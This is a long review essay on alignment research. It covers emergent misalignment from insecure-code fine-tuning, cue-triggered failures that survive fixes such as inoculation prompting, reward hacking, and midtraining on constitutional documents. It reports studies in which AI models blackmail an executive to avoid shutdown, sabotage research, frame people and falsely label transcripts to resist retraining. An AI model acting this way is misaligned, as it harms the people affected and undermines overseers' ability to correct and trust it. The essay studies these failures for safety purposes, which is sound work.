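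Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites work by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to ignore the anchor. Jhang's own experiments borrow another technique used with people, averaging several estimates from the same person. Asking a model to attach a weight to each estimate produced more error than asking for unweighted estimates, by 2.75 percentage points on base-rate problems and 2.05 points on framing problems, where the same fact appears in a favourable or an unfavourable light. A prompt that had the model briefly work through the arithmetic left almost no error. Boissin's training was similarly specific, since it explained why the numbers matter in one kind of problem.

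A person who has considered the opposite once may remember to do it next week, but a model has to be given the reminder in every conversation, which a company can easily do. Kahneman blamed the failures of debiasing on the lack of such reminders in everyday life. That doesn't explain the hiring results, because the models were given an anti-bias instruction with every resume. People are often no better at ignoring what they know. Christian and Mazor point out that hindsight bias persists even when researchers tell people to overcome it or pay them to. But a model can consult a copy of itself that hasn't seen the name on a resume, which a person can't do.

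## Fine-tuned fixes that fail when cues from the original training return

Fine-tuning stores a correction in the weights, but the corrected behavior can still depend on cues in the input. The clearest evidence comes from studies in which researchers trained a failure into a model and then tried to remove it. Because they know the original training, they can put cues from it back into the input and check whether the failure returns.

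### From insecure code to bad advice

A model is misaligned if it acts against the wishes or interests of the people it works for. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misaligned in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not told about. In conversations unrelated to code, the models praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński and colleagues describe. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become misaligned, so practice at programming was not the cause.

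In this first experiment, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, but about 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether three common fixes remove the misalignment or only make it depend on cues from the original training. They used Betley's eight questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers for alignment and coherence, and the researchers left out the incoherent answers.

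### Mixing in harmless data

The first fix is to dilute the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two in various proportions, then asked the model the same eight questions with and without a cue. The cue was a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code in training | Cue | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
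|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% | None | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% | Python format | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Python format | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Even the models trained on data that was 90% insecure code looked almost harmless without the Python-format cue. When the cue was present, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in the Python format, so the format alone does not produce them. The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern when trained on insecure code and when trained on bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

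In a second version, the good and bad data were much more alike. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves, and every other dish was safe. GPT-4o trained with 20% poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a bored user's question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry.

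The fish result is less clear-cut in GPT-4.1. In the appendix, GPT-4.1 gives some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisoned recipes, although Dubiński and colleagues write that these questions produced none at any proportion. Comparison with a model trained on safe fish recipes would also help, because the maritime questions differ from the ordinary ones in more than the cue.

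Adding harmless data can make the failure worse when the cue is present. On one question, where the user offers to grant the model a wish, GPT-4o was more misaligned under the Python cue at some intermediate shares of insecure code than at larger ones. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger version of this effect. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the model fine-tuned on those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

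Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the original lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the cue (Michael) always occur together, so either could account for the German. Regression with a penalty on large coefficients gives most of the credit to the bigger feature. To use invented numbers, if the task feature has size 10 and the cue has size 1, the cheapest fit gives the cue only 1/101 of the effect, because credit goes by the square of the size. A later conversation with Michael contains the cue but not the task, so almost nothing carries over. The added lists contain the task without the German, which leaves the cue as the only explanation. With $n_p$ original examples and $n_c$ added ones, the share of the trait that appears when the cue is present is

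$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the added examples match the original task, while $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly the penalty holds back the task and the cue. The researchers chose $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration. With these values, 5,000 original examples alone give $L \approx 3\%$, and adding 100,000 well-matched examples raises $L$ to about 76%. Because the constants are illustrative, the closeness to 72% means little, but the formula gets the direction right. The formula doesn't explain why enough original examples can sometimes teach the trait on their own.

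Unlike the number lists, insecure code makes models misaligned even when no other data is mixed in. Adding harmless data narrows that failure to inputs with the cue, whereas in the German case it creates a new failure. In both cases, good examples without the cue make the model more likely to tie the bad behavior to the cue.

### Harmless training afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem late can train the misaligned model further on good conversations. After training on 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on the ordinary questions and 0.41% with the cue.

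So some misalignment remained, but very little. Even pooled over three training runs, 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400. Dubiński and colleagues call the misalignment substantial on two of the eight questions, which seems too strong, since those two would average only about 1.6% even if all the bad answers came from them. The consistency of the effect is more convincing than its size. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also stayed more misaligned with the cue than without it, as did a model that got its harmless examples from a different dataset.

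The order of training seems to matter a lot. Across both stages, more than a third of the examples in this experiment were insecure code, yet the rate with the cue was about a fiftieth of the rate when GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code. For a developer choosing between the two fixes, this is a strong reason to train on good data last. It doesn't show whether the later training removed the tendency from the weights or masked it, because either could produce a low rate under this cue.

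### Asking for the bad behavior during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer trains a model on examples of an unwanted behavior under a system prompt that requests or permits it, then removes the prompt when people use the model. Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the models were much less misaligned when tested without it.

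The idea is that the prompt already makes the bad examples more probable, so the model has less to learn from them. Suppose a model gives an insecure line of code a probability of 1 in 1,000 after an ordinary request, and 1 in 2 after being told that it is evil (both figures are invented). The line contributes $\log 0.001 \approx -6.9$ to the training score in the first case and $\log 0.5 \approx -0.7$ in the second. Training can raise the score far less in the second case, so it should change the model's general tendencies less. Anything the model does learn, it learns with the prompt present, so the prompt can become a cue for that behavior.

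Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 this way in the experiment described earlier, where system prompts about truth-seeking or plain speaking were enough to bring out misalignment. Misalignment rates reached 31% across the prompts they tried, which included the original evil prompt.

The comparison models trained on secure code stayed aligned under the harmless prompts, so neither those prompts nor ordinary code training can have caused the misalignment. But these models were trained without the evil prompt, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the insecure code from the effect of training under that prompt.

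Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, plus 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in the same format as the 90 questions, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona largely disappeared without the prompt but returned almost every time the researchers restored it. In some models, the persona also returned under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", at rates of up to 90%.

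The second cue is weaker evidence than the inoculation prompt, because models without any inoculation also claimed to be Hitler more often when told to be funny (69%). The inoculation prompt reduced the rate to zero in models that had never trained with it, so its effect in the inoculated models must come from the training. Which cues bring the persona back also depends on the wording of the inoculation prompt. When the prompt was instead about answering personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, the persona returned only under that prompt and close paraphrases.

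Clarke and colleagues found that an inoculated model can behave almost normally when its training cue returns, but misbehave more often if some harmless data are mixed into its training. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a grading rule, all with a system prompt saying that its only goal was to pass the grading script. When they tested the model with that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When they replaced 80% of the training examples with the model's own normal answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%. The 6.7% and 15.7% figures are on the high side because each comes from the worst point in its training run. The rate did not rise this way when the harmless data were math problems, which matches the regression model's prediction for examples unlike the original task.

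*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent accidental cues by using an invented word that no user would type. Every other cue the researchers tried still raised misalignment, although the same prompts had made no difference before the model trained on risky advice.

Inoculation works better when the prompts on the clean examples vary. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied training sets in which only 5% of the examples were free of the unwanted behavior. They repeated these clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training, each time under a prompt that did not ask for the behavior, and kept the inoculation prompt on the rest. In all six setups, including one on sycophancy, the models showed the behavior less under prompts that didn't request it than models given plain inoculation, though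 still somewhat more than models trained entirely on clean examples. They could still produce the behavior on request, which shows that they kept the ability but is not evidence of masking.

### A model's own answers and its reasoning

If inoculation works by making bad examples unsurprising, it should work best on examples the model would have written itself under the same prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested this mostly with false answers to trivia questions, such as that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun. The inoculation prompt asked for wrong answers to trivia and truthful, helpful answers to everything else, and it produced almost no misalignment in the original models. They trained each model on either its own false answers or another model's. The last row of the table comes from a version of the teaching experiment described earlier, in which the cue is a note about class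 materials.

| Model and training data | Another model's answers | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia, longer prompt | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia, longer prompt | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |

The figures are rates of misaligned answers with the training cue restored. Training on its own answers helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably but barely helped Qwen3-32B. This may be partly due to how the researchers selected the answers. They discarded any that broke an arbitrary rule, such as containing a word beginning with "a", so that a model would have something to learn from its own writing. With a stricter rule, the two sources differed more, and Qwen3-32B also did better on its own answers, at 2.3% compared with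 11.5%. When Dubiński and colleagues sorted answers from five models by how improbable they were for the model being trained, misalignment mostly rose with improbability, which fits the explanation.

Reasoning also seems to help. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.4% after training on answers that Qwen3-32B wrote without reasoning first, 6.3% when Qwen reasoned first but its reasoning was left out of the training data, and 3.1% when the reasoning was included. The text of the reasoning therefore accounts for only a small part of the drop.

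### Why a harmless prompt can act as a cue

Some cues can bring a failure back even though they look nothing like the original training. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in a model inoculated with the evil prompt. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) asked whether such prompts are more alike in the model's hidden states than in their wording.

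They inoculated small Qwen models against several kinds of harmful advice. The 7-billion-weight version gave 1.2% misaligned answers with no system prompt and 48.1% with the evil prompt restored, though that prompt does ask for bad behavior. The researchers then tried many other system prompts. For each prompt $t$ they recorded the model's activations $h(q,t)$ just before it answered a question $q$, and compared them with $\mu$, the average activations on the inoculated training examples:

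$$a(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(h(q,t),\, \mu\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Prompts with a higher $a(t)$ tended to bring back more misalignment, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in a larger one. Similarity in the meaning of the text had weaker correlations, 0.67 and 0.51. These are only correlations, because Kwon and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the misalignment also changed.

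Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, did make such a change, for a related failure. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 acceptable examples, such as advice to preserve and share research data so that others can check the results. The models then gave similar advice about mobile app users' personal data. The share of misaligned answers to the privacy questions rose from 0.2%–2.4% before training to 11.9%–31.2% afterwards, depending on the model.

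In their explanation, a layer turns an input $h$ into $hW$, and fine-tuning changes the weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, so the output changes by $h\,\Delta W$. Two questions with nearly the same $h$ therefore get nearly the same change, even if the new behavior suits only one of them. Bakman and colleagues found that the research questions and the privacy questions had similar activations before training. When they reduced this similarity during training by subtracting the average activations of the privacy questions, misalignment fell in most of their settings. The models also learned the intended behavior less well, which may explain some of the fall.

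This could be how cues work after a fix. A request for a Python string may make an ordinary question similar enough to the insecure-code examples for the old weight changes to take effect, while the fix acts mainly on inputs that resemble conversation. This is only a possibility, because Bakman and colleagues distinguish context confusion from emergent misalignment. They found that the activation directions behind their three failures were nearly unrelated to one another, whereas earlier work on emergent misalignment found that different bad datasets led to similar directions.

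Whatever the mechanism, the results of their attempted fixes are consistent with Dubiński's. Up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce the bad privacy advice, but about 50 examples of good privacy advice returned it to its original level. A developer can write those 50 examples only after learning that the problem is with privacy advice.

### Cheating on coding tests

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a failure that arose more realistically. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. Models earned a reward when their programs passed the tests, but loopholes let programs pass without solving the problem. Models that learned to use these loopholes, a form of reward hacking, also became misaligned in other situations. According to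 *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the results included sabotage of safety research and reasoning about harmful goals.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task over many steps. More diverse safety training removed it on the agentic tasks too. This is encouraging, but broader training also leaves fewer situations outside the training in which a conditional failure could appear.

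Inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest it did so well there because the models trained on their own answers, reasoned before answering, and were tested without the inoculation prompt. When MacDiarmid's team instead rewrote finished transcripts to include such a prompt and fine-tuned on those, misalignment remained, especially on agentic tests.

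Replications have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). The models learned to cheat in most runs but did not consistently become misaligned. In one of the worst runs, a 7-billion-parameter model had an average misalignment rate of 12.8% across the tests, mostly because it framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one scenario. Inoculation had no clear benefit, and the highest rates on two of the tests came from models trained with inoculation prompts. The inoculation result comes from one small model with a single run per prompt, so it is weak evidence against the method.

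Jose and Stastny ran a stronger test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with five runs per condition. They used coding problems with deliberately wrong test cases, so models had to cheat to pass. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation became misaligned, but inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. To tell whether inoculation had removed the tendency or masked it, one would also need the scores with the inoculation prompt, or something like it, put back.

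Reinforcement learning alone has produced even less misalignment. Researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b this way, without hints or documents about the loopholes. Both models discovered many ways to cheat and used some of them on new coding tasks, but their scores on MacDiarmid's misalignment tests stayed near zero. Fine-tuning on bad examples can make both models misaligned, so they aren't immune. Either cheating spreads to other behavior less readily than the Anthropic result suggests, or it spreads only under conditions that the open experiments did not reproduce.

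### Are planted failures like natural ones?

Researchers created most of these failures themselves, and the way they did so may make masking more likely. In the insecure-code experiments, all the bad examples look like programming and the harmless ones look like chat, which makes it easy for a model to tie the behavior to a cue. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from the number lists, so that nothing in the prompt distinguished the German teacher's lists, the German answers vanished completely. Sycophancy presumably comes from text and feedback on every subject and in every format, so it may have no comparable cue. A fix for it might therefore not leave this kind of conditional failure, though it could fail in other ways.

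Real training data is not uniform either, because companies assemble it from many teams and suppliers, each with its own formats. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Murray and colleagues (2026) in which leading models had picked up unintended behaviors from accidental links between format and content. Bakman and colleagues found context confusion with 391 examples from Dolly, a public dataset, where harmless questions about which option to avoid made models more likely to single out groups of job applicants to avoid. Karvonen and Marks found that racial gaps in hiring decisions, which nobody had deliberately introduced, returned when they added a company's name and culture to the prompt.

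Golechha and colleagues propose judging a planted failure by whether the training that produced it could plausibly happen in practice. By that standard, MacDiarmid's cheating models are the best stand-in for natural failures, the insecure code is weaker, and the Hitler persona is weaker still. The percentages from the weaker cases probably shouldn't be applied to natural failures. But a model with a natural failure can likewise pass the usual test after any of these fixes and still have the failure.

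Natural failures could be harder to fix. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good behavior. The model came to agree, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that training on such documents can create a new association but does not easily override one the model already has, in this case between cheating and being bad.

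Planted failures are also much easier to test, because the researchers know which cues to restore. Kwon's method of ranking prompts requires activations from the original training examples, which a developer who inherits a sycophantic model doesn't have. If that developer searches for cues and finds none, the fix may have worked, or the search may have missed the right prompt.

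## Fine-tuning that holds up in situations unlike its training data

In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude models would sometimes resort to blackmail. Nobody had trained them to do this, so the company had no original examples from which to work out the cues that triggered it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most efficient of Anthropic's fixes used conversations in which the model only gave people advice, yet it almost eliminated the failure in tests where the model acted on its own. This is the strongest evidence so far that fine-tuning can work in situations very different from its training examples.

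### Blackmail at a fictional company

In the blackmail test, which Anthropic published in June 2025, a model plays Alex, an AI agent that reads and sends email for a fictional company. The emails reveal that an executive, Kyle, will shut Alex down at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. The researchers made blackmail seem like the only way out by writing that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive was out of reach. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Models behaved well when the emails contained neither a threat to replace them nor a conflict with their assigned goal.

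Kutasov and colleagues combined this test with two others, in which a model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They considered three possible explanations for the bad behavior: Anthropic's safety training accidentally rewarded it, training on other skills produced it as a side effect, or a gap in the safety training left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining.

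Kutasov and colleagues favor a gap in Claude 4's safety training as the explanation for its behavior in the blackmail test. Nearly all the safety data Anthropic used came from ordinary chats in which the model used no tools. They think that a model in the test therefore treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way science fiction about AI often goes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier evidence consistent with this account from Ji and colleagues, who found that models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies from pretraining.

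A sabotage test about cancer research provides some support. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. The safety training had apparently tied good behavior partly to the name. The name can't have been the whole problem, though, because the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misbehavior fell during reinforcement learning even in a model that had received no special treatment, so this training can't have been causing it. But the tasks were all meant to make the model harmless, so the result is little evidence about whether training on coding or other skills had contributed.

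### Right answers with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious fix, which was to train on scenarios like the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not use the unethical option, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on those. Its average rate of misaligned actions on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every training example showed the right behavior in a very similar situation.

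They then generated new answers with extra system prompt instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The AI still did the right thing in every example, but it discussed why more often. Without the instructions, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats dwells on a rival system's flaws and spends only a couple of sentences ruling out sabotage. An AI in an answer written with the instructions explains that changing performance data would falsify records, and plans to object openly to the unfair comparison instead. Training on the best set of these answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

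The third kind of data resembled the tests less, because a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. The model declines to name a figure, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

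| Data used to fine-tune Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, right behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with more ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, scaled up | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well on the three tests as training on the largest set of near-test scenarios, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. It also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehavior. The audit result matters more because a model can do well on the three tests by learning how to behave in those scenarios, but neither kind of data resembled the whole audit.

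However, the advice data had an advantage besides its subject. In the last step, a fresh copy of Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the model's rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. They didn't use this step for the near-test answers, which they produced with extra instructions and a filter. The two datasets therefore differ in both the kind of scenario and the quality of the answers. Rewriting both sets in the same way would separate the two effects.

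It is also unclear what the rewriting improved about the answers. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but a rewritten answer may also be more careful, more specific or more consistent with the other answers. To isolate the effect of the reasons, one would have to remove them and leave the recommendations unchanged.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried something close to this with small models. They rewrote advice so that it kept its practical recommendation but gave ordinary practical reasons instead of reasons about animal suffering. Models trained on the original advice showed more concern for animals on new questions than models trained on this version. But the score measured expressed concern, which the original advice had directly demonstrated, so this is weaker support than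 it looks.

De la Fuente and Conmy's simplest experiment suggests that when adding a reason to training data changes a model's behavior, the content of the reason may not account for the whole effect. They trained a model on math problems with the final answer in a box, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. It did so 10.3% of the time. When each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. But a sentence saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems raised it to 62.5%, which they can't explain. Other irrelevant sentences raised the rate less, and only the real reason made boxing almost universal.

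Explanations may not be the only way to get a broad effect. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction to OpenAI's ordinary reinforcement learning. They used realistic conversations on many subjects, without first training the model on documents about the traits. The model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than a model given the same amount of training without this data. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and cheating in other areas. Like Anthropic's advice data, these conversations present varied, difficult situations and aim at a general trait.

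Teaching people a principle had narrower effects in Boissin's experiments, but a few minutes of explanation is hardly comparable to 3 million tokens of advice. Long statistics courses are a closer match, and what people learn in them does seem to carry over to new situations.

### Why Sonnet 4.5 looks like a narrow fix

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the near-test scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic had not trained on those scenarios. Opus 4.5 also scored 0% on the old tests, so those tests barely distinguished it from Sonnet 4.5.

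This is the clearest case of a narrow fix in a released model, although the models differ in many other ways. The experiments with Sonnet 4 are better controlled because all the versions started from the same model. In those experiments too, training on near-test scenarios lowered the test scores without reducing misbehavior on the broader audit. Sonnet 4.5's clean score may be partly due to the model recognizing the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognizing the test.

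A narrow fix of this kind can be worse than none. Before the fix, Anthropic could tell from the blackmail test that something was wrong with the model more generally. Afterwards the test no longer showed this, although most of the problem remained. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on a test is reasonable for a narrow problem, such as one trick for getting around a model's safeguards, but not when the test is used to detect a broad one.

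### Documents and stories

If models blackmail because of what they learned about AI in pretraining, changing what they learned should help, even without examples of how to behave. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training a base model on invented documents and then fine-tuning it on a small, general set of chats. Some documents were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution. Others were stories in which an AI behaves admirably, with narration of its reasons and state of mind. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations with users.

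Training on a large set of documents with an emphasis on stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% starting rate is higher than the 22% for Sonnet 4 because this model had much less training and the figure covers only blackmail. The two results therefore don't show which method works better. A 19% rate would be unacceptable in a product, but the reduction is large for training material so unlike the test. The rate was still falling as the researchers increased the documents to 350 million tokens.

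Models whose answers to open-ended questions about their values were more in line with the constitution also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had done more than memorize it. But they had not fully adopted it. Their answers differed when they were asked what Claude thinks rather than what "you" think, and so did Opus 4.5's. Kutasov and colleagues don't know why documents work better than chats for teaching the constitution, or whether any stories about a kind AI would work as well as theirs.

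To check whether the effect lasts, they also put four versions of a Haiku-sized model, three of them trained on constitutional documents, through reinforcement learning. The versions trained on documents kept their lead, and all of them improved. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction as the documents. The result doesn't show that the effect would survive training that rewards something else.

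In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues made the safety tasks in reinforcement learning more varied by adding more complex system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed. Scores on the three tests improved somewhat faster with the more varied tasks, which fits MacDiarmid's finding that more diverse safety training worked where chat-like training had failed.

### Teaching the rules before the examples

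*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) turned training on documents into a general method. The developer trains a base model on many documents discussing its model spec, a written description of how the model should behave, before fine-tuning it on examples of good behavior. The documents are meant to determine which lesson the model learns when the examples fit more than one.

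In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same chats, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before fine-tuning, one copy was trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

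Li and colleagues then tried the method on tests in which an email agent discovers that the company may replace it. Their fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations without tools.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned actions | Qwen3-32B, misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

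Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to these last results. But the advantage of combining them shrinks with more data. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, fine-tuning alone also brought Qwen3-32B's rate near zero. The test could then no longer distinguish fine-tuning with midtraining from fine-tuning without it, so it is unclear whether midtraining would still help on a harder test.

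Li and colleagues also ran one of the better-controlled comparisons of reasons with rules, using three specs built around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values behind them, and the third added more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misalignment, but reasons worked better on one problem, in which a model twists its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this behavior fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with extra rules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with reasons and to 2% with extra rules.

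### Attempts to break the effect

Researchers outside Anthropic have had mixed results. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on advice-style conversations improved it on all four unfamiliar tests, including one where a therapist model talks to a client with delusions. Midtraining helped on most of the tests, but only after many weeks of failed attempts. Early versions could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them. The team also accidentally made one fix too broad. After training on examples of asking for clarification when a question was vague, the model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

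OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported more negative results. OpenAI trained one model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, and another on documents about AIs that choose badly. The two models differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but did not differ consistently on more realistic conversations or tasks. OpenAI left out safety training afterwards to isolate the effect of the documents. Li found that midtraining needs examples to go with it, so the missing safety training may explain part of the weak results. It can't explain all of them, because Anthropic's documents reduced blackmail when only general chats followed.

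Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the method for weak points in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. They first midtrained the model on documents that taught it to follow a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. In new cases where the charter and the cheapest price conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones where the cheapest crew was chosen against the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

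This looks less fragile given that the two motives predict different choices in only the 164 examples. A preference for cheap crews fits all 8,192 choices, whereas the charter fits only 8,028. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that midtraining has made the charter a million times more likely than price as the explanation, and that a model following the charter would pick the cheapest crew by mistake one time in ten. Each conflicting example then divides the odds by ten, so six would make the two explanations equally likely. A language model is not an ideal reasoner of this kind, but the calculation makes the result less surprising. The result is still a problem for developers, whose real training data surely contain some examples that reward the wrong motive. Asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change, because it endorsed the charter in conversation about as much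 as before.

Models only partly followed rules that the fine-tuning examples did not cover. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of those examples. Midtraining raised compliance with the two clauses from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, and the gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described the clauses without showing anyone following them. In a second setting, an invented programming language, models became less likely to follow the omitted rules as fine-tuning went on. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition.

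Later training can also weaken the fix. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of Li's released versions of Qwen3-32B and trained them further on general examples unrelated to the fix. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement on the misalignment tests, and the version with midtraining had lost 39%. The exact figures are uncertain because they ran this only once for each version. Still, it is a harder test of persistence than Anthropic's, because nothing in the later training encouraged good behavior.

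### New scenarios in 2026

Claude models had clean scores on the old tests, but those tests did not cover everything the models might do as agents. In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in models from several companies, including Claude models released after Anthropic had adopted its new methods. They found cases in which agents secretly changed code, helped a user hide fraud, falsely labeled transcripts, and coached an employee to leak confidential information.

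These cases don't show that the fix for blackmail failed. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found them, and they usually ran each scenario only 20 times per model. The failures also differed from blackmail, and some came from other companies' models. In the blackmail test, a model harms someone to protect itself or its goal. In the labeling experiments, Claude models had to say whether another model had followed its instructions, when it had refused on ethical grounds. They often gave the false answer if the prompt warned that a true answer would be used to train away such refusals, and gave it much less often if the false answer would be used that way.

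A model could fail in this way because it cares about ethics, so training on ethical reasoning might make some of these failures more likely while reducing blackmail. Lynch and colleagues didn't test this, and they chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. Anthropic could find out by giving the labeling task to the versions of Sonnet 4 that it trained with and without the advice data.

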